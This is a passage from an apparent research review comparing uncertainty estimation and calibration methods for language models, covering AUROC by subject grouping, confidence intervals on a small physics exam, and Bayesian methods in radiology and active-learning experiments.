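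Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Testing Uncertainty of Large Language Models for Physics Knowledge and Reasoning* (Reganova and Steinbach, 2024) compared models' accuracy on physics questions with how much their answers varied. Most models were accurate when they were certain, but this relationship weakened as questions required more logical reasoning. In contrast, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AUROC across 80 models averaged over 10% higher in reasoning subjects than in knowledge subjects.

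Part of this disagreement comes from how the subjects are grouped. The 80-model comparison counts biology and health as reasoning subjects, along with mathematics and physics. With that grouping, Qwen 72B's average AUROC in the table's source is also higher for reasoning subjects (0.77) than for knowledge subjects (0.72), which are law, philosophy, history and psychology. But most of that difference comes from biology and health, and the average for physics and mathematics alone is only slightly above the average for knowledge subjects.

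None of these results measures how well an OBQA-trained adapter separates right from wrong answers in college physics. Researchers could calculate this from the per-question probabilities they already use for ECE, but the exams are too short for a precise estimate. With 66 right and 34 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.85.

### Noisy images and choosing what to label

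In Samplawski and colleagues' experiment with noisy radiology images, the Bayesian methods and temperature scaling made the model less certain of its wrong answers, but the comparison excludes its right answers. A model that became equally unsure of everything would do just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that a user could tell which answers to trust.

Their active-learning experiment uses uncertainty to choose which questions to label. Ensembles, TFB and ScalaBL did well, while BLoB did only about as well as dropout. On the college exams, BLoB usually lowers ECE much more than dropout does, so a method's ECE was a poor guide to its usefulness here. One reason may be that picking the ten most uncertain questions depends only on how the questions rank by uncertainty, which ECE doesn't measure.
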